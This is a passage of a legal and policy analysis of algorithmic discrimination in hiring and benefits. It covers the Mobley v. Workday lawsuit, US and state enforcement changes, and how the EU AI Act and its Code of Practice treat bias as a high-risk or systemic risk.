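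Workday replied that it only supplied software and that its customers did the hiring. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not adequately explained why a vendor should be liable, but let him try again. That July, she accepted his theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of employers, since US discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Law and the Workplace (2024) reports that Lin held Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage".

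Workday would not be liable as an agent if an employer used its platform only to apply the employer's own criteria. Lin compared the platform, used that way, to a spreadsheet. She rejected the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it intended to discriminate, so the federal claims depend on disparate impact.

The agency theory matters for harm on this scale because it let Mobley sue Workday instead of more than 100 employers, each of which held a small part of the evidence. An order against Workday could change its software for every customer, much as a vendor's update could fix the hypothetical software at all 500 firms.

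### A collective that might include millions

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which others can join by opting in. It covers applicants aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Under Lin's definition, applicants were denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or Workday rejected them automatically.

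Workday objected that the collective was too big. It said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period, so a notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin answered that if so, it was because Workday had been "plausibly accused of discriminating against a broad swath of applicants". She saw no reason an accusation of widespread discrimination should make it harder to tell people about the case.

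That figure overstates how many people Workday's AI could have harmed. It counts applications from people of all ages and applications to employers that had turned the AI features off. Most applications also fail for ordinary reasons. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that, by the plaintiffs' figures, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million job offers. Even perfectly fair software would therefore have left more than 300 million applications without an offer.

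Under Lin's reasoning, the injury to an applicant who wants a court to stop a discriminatory practice is the loss of a chance to compete on equal terms, so they do not have to show that they would have got the job. Their qualifications may still matter if they seek compensation. The law can therefore recognise the kind of harm that Creel thinks employers do when they never properly consider someone, but it does not necessarily compensate for it.

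The May 2025 decision came at an early stage, and Lin applied a standard close to mere plausibility. Its only direct effect was to let the court notify people who might want to join. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a history of the case, notes that she approved a notification plan in December 2025. In July 2025 she had also extended the collective to applicants assessed by HiredScore, a second set of AI features, although Workday objected that it was a separate product with different algorithms.

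### Evidence the plaintiffs cannot get

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to know how the software scored people in different groups. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied their request for the results of Workday's own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the data.

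Beeler also held that Workday did not have to produce some of the other data because it did not have enough control over it. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), this finding depended almost entirely on the wording of Workday's contracts, under which customers own their data and Workday stores each customer's data separately. She did order Workday to hand over the records it files with the government about its own workforce, but these are a poor substitute for applicants' scores.

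A vendor that tests for bias under its lawyers' direction can learn of a problem without rejected applicants ever finding out, which weakens the claim that the law will stop a bad system early. Without legal privilege, companies might test less, because opponents could use every result against them. But outside researchers found the disparities in the hiring study only because pymetrics voluntarily gave them its records, and a vendor facing a lawsuit has little reason to do the same.

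*These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work* (Rumage, 2026) describes a proposed class action against Eightfold, another hiring platform, under a different statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold evaluates them with data they can't see or dispute, and the case may decide whether such platforms have to follow the rules for background checks. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could correct errors about themselves, but they would still need other people's results to show that a model disadvantaged a group.

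### The case in late 2026

Workday has also challenged the legal basis of the age claims, but in March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age statute. HR Dive reports that the full 7th and 11th Circuit appeals courts have held the opposite, so an older applicant might have a claim in California but not in Illinois or Florida. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that in July Lin refused to let Workday appeal this point before the rest of the case was finished.

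The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to represent nationwide classes. Unlike the age collective, a class can include people who never opt in. Workday responded on November 10 with two filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company opposed the classes, which would cover alleged discrimination by race, sex, age and disability at hundreds of employers over six years. It also asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. If she agrees, they will have to sue individually. She has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027.

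Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. It adds that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. No court has yet accepted these arguments, and some of the gaps Workday points to may result from limits on what the plaintiffs could obtain.

Workday also argues that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is some evidence against AI having caused their rejections, but a moderate effect would be hard to detect this way. If software cut a person's chance of an interview from 5% to 3%, someone who sent 100 applications would expect three interviews instead of five, a difference that luck could easily hide. The plaintiffs would need interview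 rates for thousands of applicants to detect such an effect.

Workday also denies that it operates a single system. It says that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. If that is right, the plaintiffs may be unable to sue as a group, but it is also less likely that one model is shutting the same people out everywhere. Bias in a more uniform system can do more damage, but a court can also more easily deal with everyone's claims together. That is harder when the harm comes from many slightly different systems, even if their biases are similar.

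The case shows that US courts do not turn plaintiffs away because of a case's size alone, but also that they work slowly. By the time of the hearing, four years after Mobley sued, Workday's customers will have processed hundreds of millions more applications. A quick, independent audit would have been better for everybody, because the lawsuit has not protected people rejected by the tools in the meantime if the tools are biased, except through any caution it has encouraged, and Workday will have spent four years fighting a false accusation if they are fair.

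The case may end without an answer. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, suspects Workday is trying to narrow the dispute so it can settle before the courts make law that would harm its business. In January 2026 Lin questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers could handle a class action, and said there was evidence they had been "asleep at the wheel".

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

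The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing its own guidance on assessing software for adverse impact, but it later deleted that guidance. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump signed an executive order on April 23, 2025, directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate-impact theory to enforce civil rights laws.

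The EEOC then told its staff to close, by the end of September 2025, all pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to do the same in its lending rules.

The order's main argument is that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to consider race to avoid being sued, which is itself discrimination. This risk is real, since audits have found that several recent language models slightly favour Black applicants, possibly because their developers overcorrected for bias in the training data. But US law already lets employers keep a practice they can justify, and they can change a biased criterion without hiring by quota.

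An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs like Mobley can still rely on the disparate impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991. But they have lost the help of an agency that can demand an employer's records without first persuading a judge to certify a class. That is a considerable loss, because victims of biased software have so little evidence of their own. The government could still pursue a company that acted as iTutorGroup did, since direct discrimination remains a federal priority, but it would be less likely to pursue one whose neutral-looking model had the same effect.

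### State laws fill part of the gap

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. California's civil rights regulator issued rules, in force since October 2025, confirming that the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated systems. A court may consider whether employers tested for bias, and employers must keep the relevant data for four years. The retention requirement helps with one of the problems in Mobley's case, because claimants can't obtain data that no one has kept.

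California law may also protect people who live elsewhere. Lin ruled in June 2026 that out-of-state applicants could use it against Workday, because they alleged that the company designed, trained and ran its screening tools at its California headquarters. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, reports that she also rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if the employer was. If her ruling survives, California law could reach many of the country's hiring tools, because many software companies have their headquarters in the state.

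The same ruling let a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer pursue a disability claim. Lin had dismissed an earlier version because it did not explain how software could detect either condition. The new complaint suggested the software might infer them from employment gaps and medical leave. Workday had disputed only the plaintiff's right to add this theory, so Lin did not decide whether it was convincing.

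Colorado's 2024 AI act was meant to prevent harm by requiring developers and users of AI in important decisions to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. After objections from industry, legislators postponed the act to June 2026. In May 2026, they replaced it with a narrower law that relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review and takes effect in January 2027. The new law will make people more likely to learn that a system rejected them, which would help claimants, but it does not impose the original act's general duty of care on companies.

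In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It singled out Colorado's on the grounds that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers, and it directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order does not itself cancel any state law, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI rules. But a state that wants to regulate biased software now has to expect the federal government to challenge it in court.

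Connecticut has taken a smaller step. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that employers there have not been able to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026. This probably changes less than it seems to, because US courts had already held that employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring to someone else.

A rule can achieve little without enforcement, as in New York City. The city's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for a violation. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

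### Britain and Germany

British law still resembles the EU directives, which the Equality Act 2010 put into effect. It bans indirect discrimination and moves the burden of proof to the defendant once a claimant has established a basic case. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called the wider law on AI patchy and confused. It found that people harmed by AI might be unable to get redress because of gaps between regulators and because they often don't know that an organisation has used AI on them, but it did not find that rights against discrimination were missing.

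The committee especially criticised how companies share liability. It found that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass responsibility to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot a problem. The dispute between Mobley and Workday is similar, but the committee wants Parliament to resolve the issue instead of leaving it to a judge's reading of the word "agent". It also wants a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI and strong penalties for organisations that damage human rights.

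Its evidence included systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A prisoner who gets an unfair risk score has even less chance than a job applicant of gathering comparative statistics.

Germany is revising the General Equal Treatment Act, which implements the EU directives. The legal scholars Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* ("a new law for yesterday"), object that the draft takes no account of algorithmic discrimination. They give the example of a delivery service that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its identity check did not recognise his face. Discrimination by software would remain illegal under the draft, because the act's general ban applies whoever or whatever makes the decision. But claimants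 would still have the same difficulty proving it, even as employers hand more decisions to software.

### Mending the law or reclassifying the risk

The evidence is mixed for the first step of the bounded-harm argument, that the harm to each person is limited and can be compensated. The claim holds for a few thousand dollars in extra interest, but not for ten years without work. The second step, that somebody is already liable, is mostly right, though a US vendor became answerable only through a contested ruling, and the directives do not protect some groups outside employment. The third step is the weakest. Regulators and courts have stopped crude systems, but there is little sign that they can reliably find a subtle bias before it has affected many people.

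Supporters of the argument can reasonably reply that weak enforcement is a reason to mend the law. The police solve few burglaries, but few people consider burglary a catastrophe. Legislators could require vendors to keep records by demographic group, let regulators inspect bias tests, and make vendors directly liable. None of these reforms requires putting discrimination in the same category as biological weapons.

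Calling algorithmic discrimination catastrophic would not solve the problem of proving it, because a screening tool's effect depends partly on who applies for the job and how each employer configures the tool. Some precautions are still possible before a tool is used, and the EU AI Act requires them for hiring software without treating discrimination as a catastrophe.

However, if the argument relies only on the fact that the law already covers discrimination, it would also exclude hacking and murder from catastrophic AI risk, since criminal law covers both. California still passed SB 53 to reduce the risk that AI would contribute to them. Excluding discrimination requires showing that its harm is easier to contain. The best reason to think so is that the harm builds up over years rather than hours, which gives courts and regulators time to act if they are looking for it.

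The bounded-harm argument also depends on the state being willing to enforce the law, even against itself. Uyghurs in Xinjiang could not have sued to make the police turn off their platform. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court upheld the tax authority's harsh repayment rule for years before changing course in 2019. The law worked better in Australia, where Deanna Amato challenged her Robodebt in the Federal Court in June 2019 and the government conceded by November that the debt was unlawful. But by then the scheme had been running for about four years and had reached hundreds of thousands of people.

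A catastrophic-risk regime would have the same weakness, because it too depends on a willing government. When Britain's government renamed its AI safety institute, it could drop bias from the institute's work in a day. The April 2025 order changed US enforcement almost as quickly, but it could not change the statute or stop private lawsuits. Rights that people can enforce themselves may therefore last longer than a government's decision to prioritize a risk.

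How well the law is enforced also affects how severe discrimination can become. In the hypothetical lending case, banks wrongly refused two million people over five years, at a cost of $6 billion. If a regulator had compared repayment records and stopped the model after one year, banks would have wrongly refused 400,000 people at a cost of $1.2 billion, assuming the refusals were spread evenly over the five years.

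## How the EU AI Act deals with discriminatory systems

The European Parliament and Council adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its rules on discrimination depend mostly on what a system is for. A chatbot that suggests recipes faces hardly any rules about bias. If a company uses the chatbot's language model to build software that ranks job applicants, that software is a high-risk AI system, and the company has to look for bias before selling it. These duties could catch discrimination earlier than a lawsuit would. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

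The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. It sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss for a system to count as "high-risk", and the high-risk class includes some safety components in lifts and toys as well as hiring software. The classification shows that legislators wanted precautions against discrimination, but not that they considered it catastrophic.

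### Banned practices

Article 5 bans a few practices, and most of the bans have applied since February 2025. With narrow exceptions, nobody may use AI to infer a person's race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, such as an image of their face. The Act also bans using AI to score people on their behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or counts against them in an unrelated setting. Using AI to predict from a profile or personality traits alone that someone will commit a crime is banned too, but police may still use software to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime.

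A further ban, in effect since December 2, 2026, covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Legislators described such images as abuse of women in particular. The ban would not have stopped everything users did with Grok, because it excludes pictures in which intimate parts stay covered, and many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis.

None of these bans covers an ordinary biased hiring or lending model. Article 5 would not prohibit such software even if it rejected every woman, though using it would break equality law. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, so a government could try to avoid the bans by claiming that a platform like the one in Xinjiang serves only that purpose.

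### The list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. In hiring, it covers software that targets job adverts, filters applications or evaluates candidates, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. It also covers credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, public authorities' decisions about essential benefits, and police assessments of whether someone is likely to reoffend. The list does not name software that private landlords use to screen tenants, although some of this software might count as credit scoring.

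The Dutch benefits model would very probably be high-risk under the Act, because Annex III includes systems that help authorities to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and Robodebt only did arithmetic that officials had specified.

A listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that this exemption never applies to systems that profile people. A vendor that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system.

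The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples of which hiring tools count as high-risk. A tool that ranks CVs is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt. A tool that extracts information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search is also exempt, which is more questionable. If that tool regularly misread foreign qualifications, recruiters who searched for a degree would miss applicants who had earned one abroad.

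### Looking for bias before a system is sold

Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Under Article 9, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, and reduce those risks to an acceptable level. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it sets in advance. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025), an analysis of the Act's fairness rules, notes that the first draft of Article 9 did not mention fundamental rights. EU governments added them in 2022.

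The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against any they find. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used.

Providers must also examine their assumptions about what the data measure. This is useful because the US health care algorithm went wrong when its designers assumed that the cost of past care measured need, a mistake that adding more Black patients to the data would not have corrected.

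Meding objects that Article 10 covers the data that go into a system but not its decisions. The Act deals directly with biased outputs only in systems that keep learning after release, where unfair decisions could become training data. This criticism is right about Article 10 but less convincing about the Act as a whole, because Article 9 covers risks from the complete system and the provider's technical documentation must include measures of "potentially discriminatory impacts". A provider that cleaned its data but ignored a large gap in selection rates would have trouble showing that it had managed the risk.

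The Act also requires human oversight. Providers must design systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, and override them. Oversight can stop an obviously absurd decision, but it is a poor way to detect discrimination. A recruiter who sees one applicant's score can't tell that the software scores a whole group slightly too low.

### Impact assessments

Article 27 requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers do not have to carry out this assessment.

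The assessment required by Article 27 must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. If the Dutch tax authority had been required to write one, someone might have asked why nationality was an indicator of risk. But Article 27 does not set a level of expected harm at which an organisation must give up a system.

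*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so national authorities may examine such systems more rigorously. Providers' duties, by contrast, are the same across the EU. On this reading, a country could demand a stricter review from its own tax authority but could not impose extra bias tests on vendors.

### Discrimination as a serious incident

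The Act comes closest to putting discrimination on a level with the gravest harms in its definition of a "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
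- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU AI Act sets no minimum number of victims for a breach of rights. Police jailed the man in the earlier example for a month after a false facial recognition match. His case did not count under SB 53, but it could count under the AI Act if his detention breached EU law on fundamental rights.

Under the Act, a provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, or ten days if someone has died. It has only two days to report a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider whose software discriminated across Europe might therefore have to report this sooner than it would a death.

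The definition decides what companies must report, and a short deadline makes sense for any harm that is spreading between countries, so neither shows that legislators considered discrimination as bad as death. Discrimination is also much easier to overlook than a death. A gap in selection rates breaches equality law only if the employer cannot justify it, and a vendor has an interest in believing that the gap is justified.

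### One hiring tool, from model to employer

Suppose a vendor uses another company's language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys the tool. The model undervalues applicants from one ethnic minority, but only when something in the CV other than their name hints at their background, such as a mention of a cultural association.

| Company | Main duties |
|---|---|
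| Model developer | Document the model, tell the vendor about its abilities and limits, and agree in writing what further help the vendor will get |
| Vendor (the "provider") | Manage risks, examine data for bias, document tests, design human oversight, register the tool and monitor it after sale |
| Supermarket (the "deployer") | Follow the instructions, assign competent staff, monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants about it |

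The model's developer has no general duty to test it for bias in hiring, because the model has no set purpose. Only developers of the most advanced models must also assess systemic risks.

The vendor is responsible for the finished tool but has never seen the data used to train the model. If the vendor trains nothing and only writes instructions for the model, Article 10 arguably covers just its testing data. Article 25 is meant to help by requiring a written agreement on the information and technical access the vendor needs. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the Act in July, made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But a small vendor has little power to bargain with a large AI developer, which may not know about the bias either.

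A vendor of hiring software might test it by swapping names on identical CVs, find no gap in the results, record this and declare that the software complies with the Act. For this type of software, no outside body has to check the declaration.

The supermarket adds a description of its company culture and tells the tool to pick the top 10% of applicants. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, details like these produced gaps that simpler tests had missed. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the supermarket must suspend the tool and alert the authorities if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk. But it does not have to compare selection rates between ethnic groups, and it may not know its applicants' ethnicity. The bias could therefore persist even if all three companies made a reasonable effort to comply.

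The vendor's duty to monitor the tool after sale is the best remaining chance of finding the bias. Monitoring would work only if the vendor collected results from its customers and had some information about applicants' backgrounds.

The protection is weaker if the supermarket skips the vendor and uses a general chatbot to rank CVs. The supermarket then becomes the provider, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, and takes on the vendor's duties, which it is poorly equipped to meet. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help by sharing documentation and known failures, but under the amended Article 25 it does not have to if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

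AI agents make it even harder to divide duties under the Act. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents widen the gaps between what model developers, vendors and users know, and that the Act does too little about the fairness of agents' decisions. For example, a hiring agent that searched the web for each applicant would use material that its vendor could not have examined in advance.

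The high-risk rules also apply to one system at a time. If 20 vendors built hiring tools on the same biased model, each would assess its own product, and national authorities would supervise them separately. Each tool might show only a small gap between groups, even if the same people did badly with all 20. The high-risk duties do not require anyone to look for that pattern, which critics of algorithmic monoculture fear most.

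### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for uses listed in Annex III by 16 months, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 for the changes, with 174 abstentions. The stated reasons were that the technical standards for compliance were late and that many countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

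If a vendor puts a hiring tool on the EU market before December 2, 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the vendor significantly changes its design. Until then, the vendor can sell the same version to new customers without meeting those duties. Vendors therefore have a reason to release products before the deadline, and perhaps to avoid redesigning a biased one afterwards. Most software changes often, so the exemption may be short-lived, but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying language model with a newer one would end it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

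Until the delayed high-risk rules apply, equality law is the main protection against biased hiring software. The Omnibus did not change the dates for the EU's rules on general-purpose models. That difference is weak evidence about the EU's priorities, since late standards were a problem specific to the high-risk rules.

Another change could make bias easier to find. Testing whether a tool disadvantages Muslims requires knowing which applicants are Muslim, but data protection law generally restricts the use of such information. It gives special protection to data on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data when they needed it to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers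 and users of other AI systems and models. Both the supermarket and the model developer in the example could now rely on it, even though the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only when this is strictly necessary, and it must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It may not let other parties see the sensitive data, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

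These safeguards protect people from misuse of very private information, but they can also make discrimination harder for outsiders to prove. Outside researchers like those who studied pymetrics could not use this exception to get a vendor's data on ethnicity, and the data might be gone by the time a rejected applicant sued. Article 4a also states that, for everyone except providers of high-risk systems, it creates no duty to look for bias, so a company that would rather not know whether its system is biased can choose not to use the data.

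### How much disparity is too much

In the hypothetical case from the first section, hiring software selected 40% of men and 28% of women. The AI Act does not specify whether that gap is acceptable. Meding points out that it neither defines "bias" nor specifies which statistical measure of fairness providers should use. Providers choose their own measures and thresholds, which invites what Meding calls "fairness hacking", or picking whichever measure makes a system look fair.

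The usual defence of the Act is that equality law already supplies the standard. Article 10 refers to discrimination "prohibited under Union law", and Meding agrees that equality law still applies to a system's decisions where the Act does not regulate them. There are also good reasons not to put a single numerical threshold in the Act. Common measures of fairness conflict mathematically, and an employer could justify a gap between groups for firefighters that might be indefensible for cashiers.

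But equality law has no fixed threshold for disparities either. In the *Seymour-Smith* case of 1999, the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. The court said this difference did not appear considerable, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, later decided that the gap was large enough to need justification, and that the government had justified the rule.

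Judges can work this way because they look at one rule after it has taken effect and hear both sides. A vendor must decide before selling its tool, without knowing who will apply or how each employer could justify a gap. Technical standards could help by specifying which groups to compare, how large a sample to use, and what size of gap calls for an investigation. The American four-fifths rule already sets a threshold for the gap. Meding warns that standards may not always be able to go beyond what the Act demands, and that they can create a false sense of safety. A vendor could meet every standard and still sell a tool that a court later found discriminatory.

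The Act may help equality law more by producing evidence than by setting limits. In the Workday case, the people suing the company could not get its bias tests because the tests were legally privileged. Under Article 77 of the Act, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a provider's documentation, including its measures of discriminatory impact, through the authority that supervises the product. Rejected applicants have no such right. They can ask for an explanation of the decision about them, but they would have to persuade an equality body to request the figures for everyone else.

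## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to one product at a time, so nobody has to check whether 20 hiring tools built on the same model all disadvantage the same people. The model's developer could test for a shared bias before any vendor starts building. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Whether they must look for discrimination depends on what that term means, and the politicians who negotiated the Act and the experts who wrote the official guidance disagree about it.

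That guidance is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the experts finished in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must consider discrimination as a possible systemic risk, but they may conclude that it isn't one. They must always treat four specified risks as systemic: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

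### The definition in Article 3(65)

The duties in Article 55 apply only to certain models. As Hacker and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a model is advanced enough if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as how many people use it. The developer must then assess the model's systemic risks, and Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a risk to be systemic:

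- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

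The Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum death toll or financial loss. Discrimination can spread through the value chain, since one biased model can affect hiring, lending and moderation products at once.

The market condition fits rights violations less naturally. It may come from the Act's legal basis, a treaty article that lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market. If "market" means commerce, discrimination meets the condition only if it does economic damage. Hacker and colleagues think it does, because biased hiring matches people with the wrong jobs and biased credit scoring keeps capital from protected groups. The amount of damage is uncertain. If the number of jobs is fixed, as Hedden and Raghavan assume, a job denied to one applicant goes to another, and the economy loses only the difference in how well they would have done the work. Hacker and colleagues prefer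 a broader reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the EU's market, so violating them on a large scale affects the market directly.

Recital 110 gives the clearest support for treating discrimination as a systemic risk. Its examples of systemic risks include the ways models can cause "harmful bias and discrimination". A recital is an introductory passage that can guide courts in reading a law but cannot override its articles. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, trace almost all of Recital 110 to a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in the Hiroshima process. Caroli helped write the Act as a European Parliament staffer.

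The recital is good evidence that legislators thought discrimination could be a systemic risk, but it doesn't show that discrimination always is one. Legislators took the examples from a document that did not contain Article 3(65)'s conditions, so they may not have checked whether each example meets them.

### Three readings of "specific"

Most of the legal argument is about the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues think could mean three things.

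It could mean that the type of risk must be absent from less capable models. Discrimination would fail this test, because older and simpler models discriminate too. But older models can also help people with cyberattacks, disinformation and bioterrorism, so the test would exclude many of the risks the rules were meant to cover.

On a much more generous reading, the most advanced models only need to have the relevant capability, even if older ones share it. Writing text would then count as a high-impact capability, and large-scale discrimination by language models would easily qualify. Hacker and colleagues would like the law to work this way but don't think it does. The Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmark scores and computing power, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models,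 also assumes in its guidelines that only the most advanced models have these capabilities.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the test should compare risk levels, so that a risk is specific if the probability and severity of harm, taken together, are significantly greater in the most advanced models. For example, an older model might give someone a little help with a biological weapon, but the risk qualifies if a newer model gives much more. This reading fits the Act's general definition of risk and Recital 110, which describes systemic risks as increasing with models' capabilities. It also has the awkward result that a risk does not count if old and new models are equally harmful, however great the harm.

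To apply this comparison to discrimination, suppose an older model's bias deprives minority applicants of two callbacks per 100 applications. Employers use it on a million applications from this minority, so the applicants lose 20,000 callbacks. A newer model's bias deprives them of only one callback per 200 applications, but employers use it on 20 million, so the applicants lose 100,000. The total loss is five times as large even though each decision is fairer. The newer model's risk could count as specific to its capabilities if employers use it more because it is more capable. If they use it more because it came free with their office software, its wider use has little to do with its capabilities.

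Hacker and colleagues' own argument is similar. They accept that research on whether bias grows with capability is mixed, but argue that organisations use advanced models more widely, people trust them more, and subtle biases persist in them. They conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk under the Act. Recent hiring audits found little or no gap between groups in most newer models, so the argument depends heavily on how widely employers and lenders use those models, and Hacker and colleagues give no figures for this use.

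Hacker and colleagues are more doubtful about hallucinations. They see only a narrow argument for classifying hallucinations as a systemic risk under the Act because newer models produce fewer false statements, even though people may be more likely to believe a capable model's mistakes. If bias in real decisions also declines as models improve, it will be nearly as hard to classify discrimination as a systemic risk.

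Hacker and colleagues would prefer that legislators change the law to define systemic risk by its effects, and set separate thresholds for which developers have duties. Such thresholds can be justified, for example to spare small companies, but they don't imply that other models are harmless. The current definition also depends on how a model compares with the most advanced ones, so a model can stop meeting it while the same banks and employers go on using the model in the same way.

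### The Digital Services Act's simpler test

An earlier EU law, the Digital Services Act, treats large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. Its systemic-risk rules apply only to online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34(1)(b) requires their providers to assess actual or foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination.

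Hacker and colleagues prefer the Digital Services Act's approach because it requires neither advanced technology nor an effect on the Union market. If a very large platform shows adverts for engineering jobs mainly to men, it has to consider the problem however old its software is. The Digital Services Act also covers how harm spreads among a platform's users, while the AI Act covers how it spreads from a model into other companies' products.

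This precedent supports including discrimination on the AI Act's list, but it is weak evidence that discrimination is catastrophic. The Digital Services Act applies "systemic" to a wide range of harms, including the spread of illegal content and damage to minors' well-being, and sets no numerical minimum for any of them.

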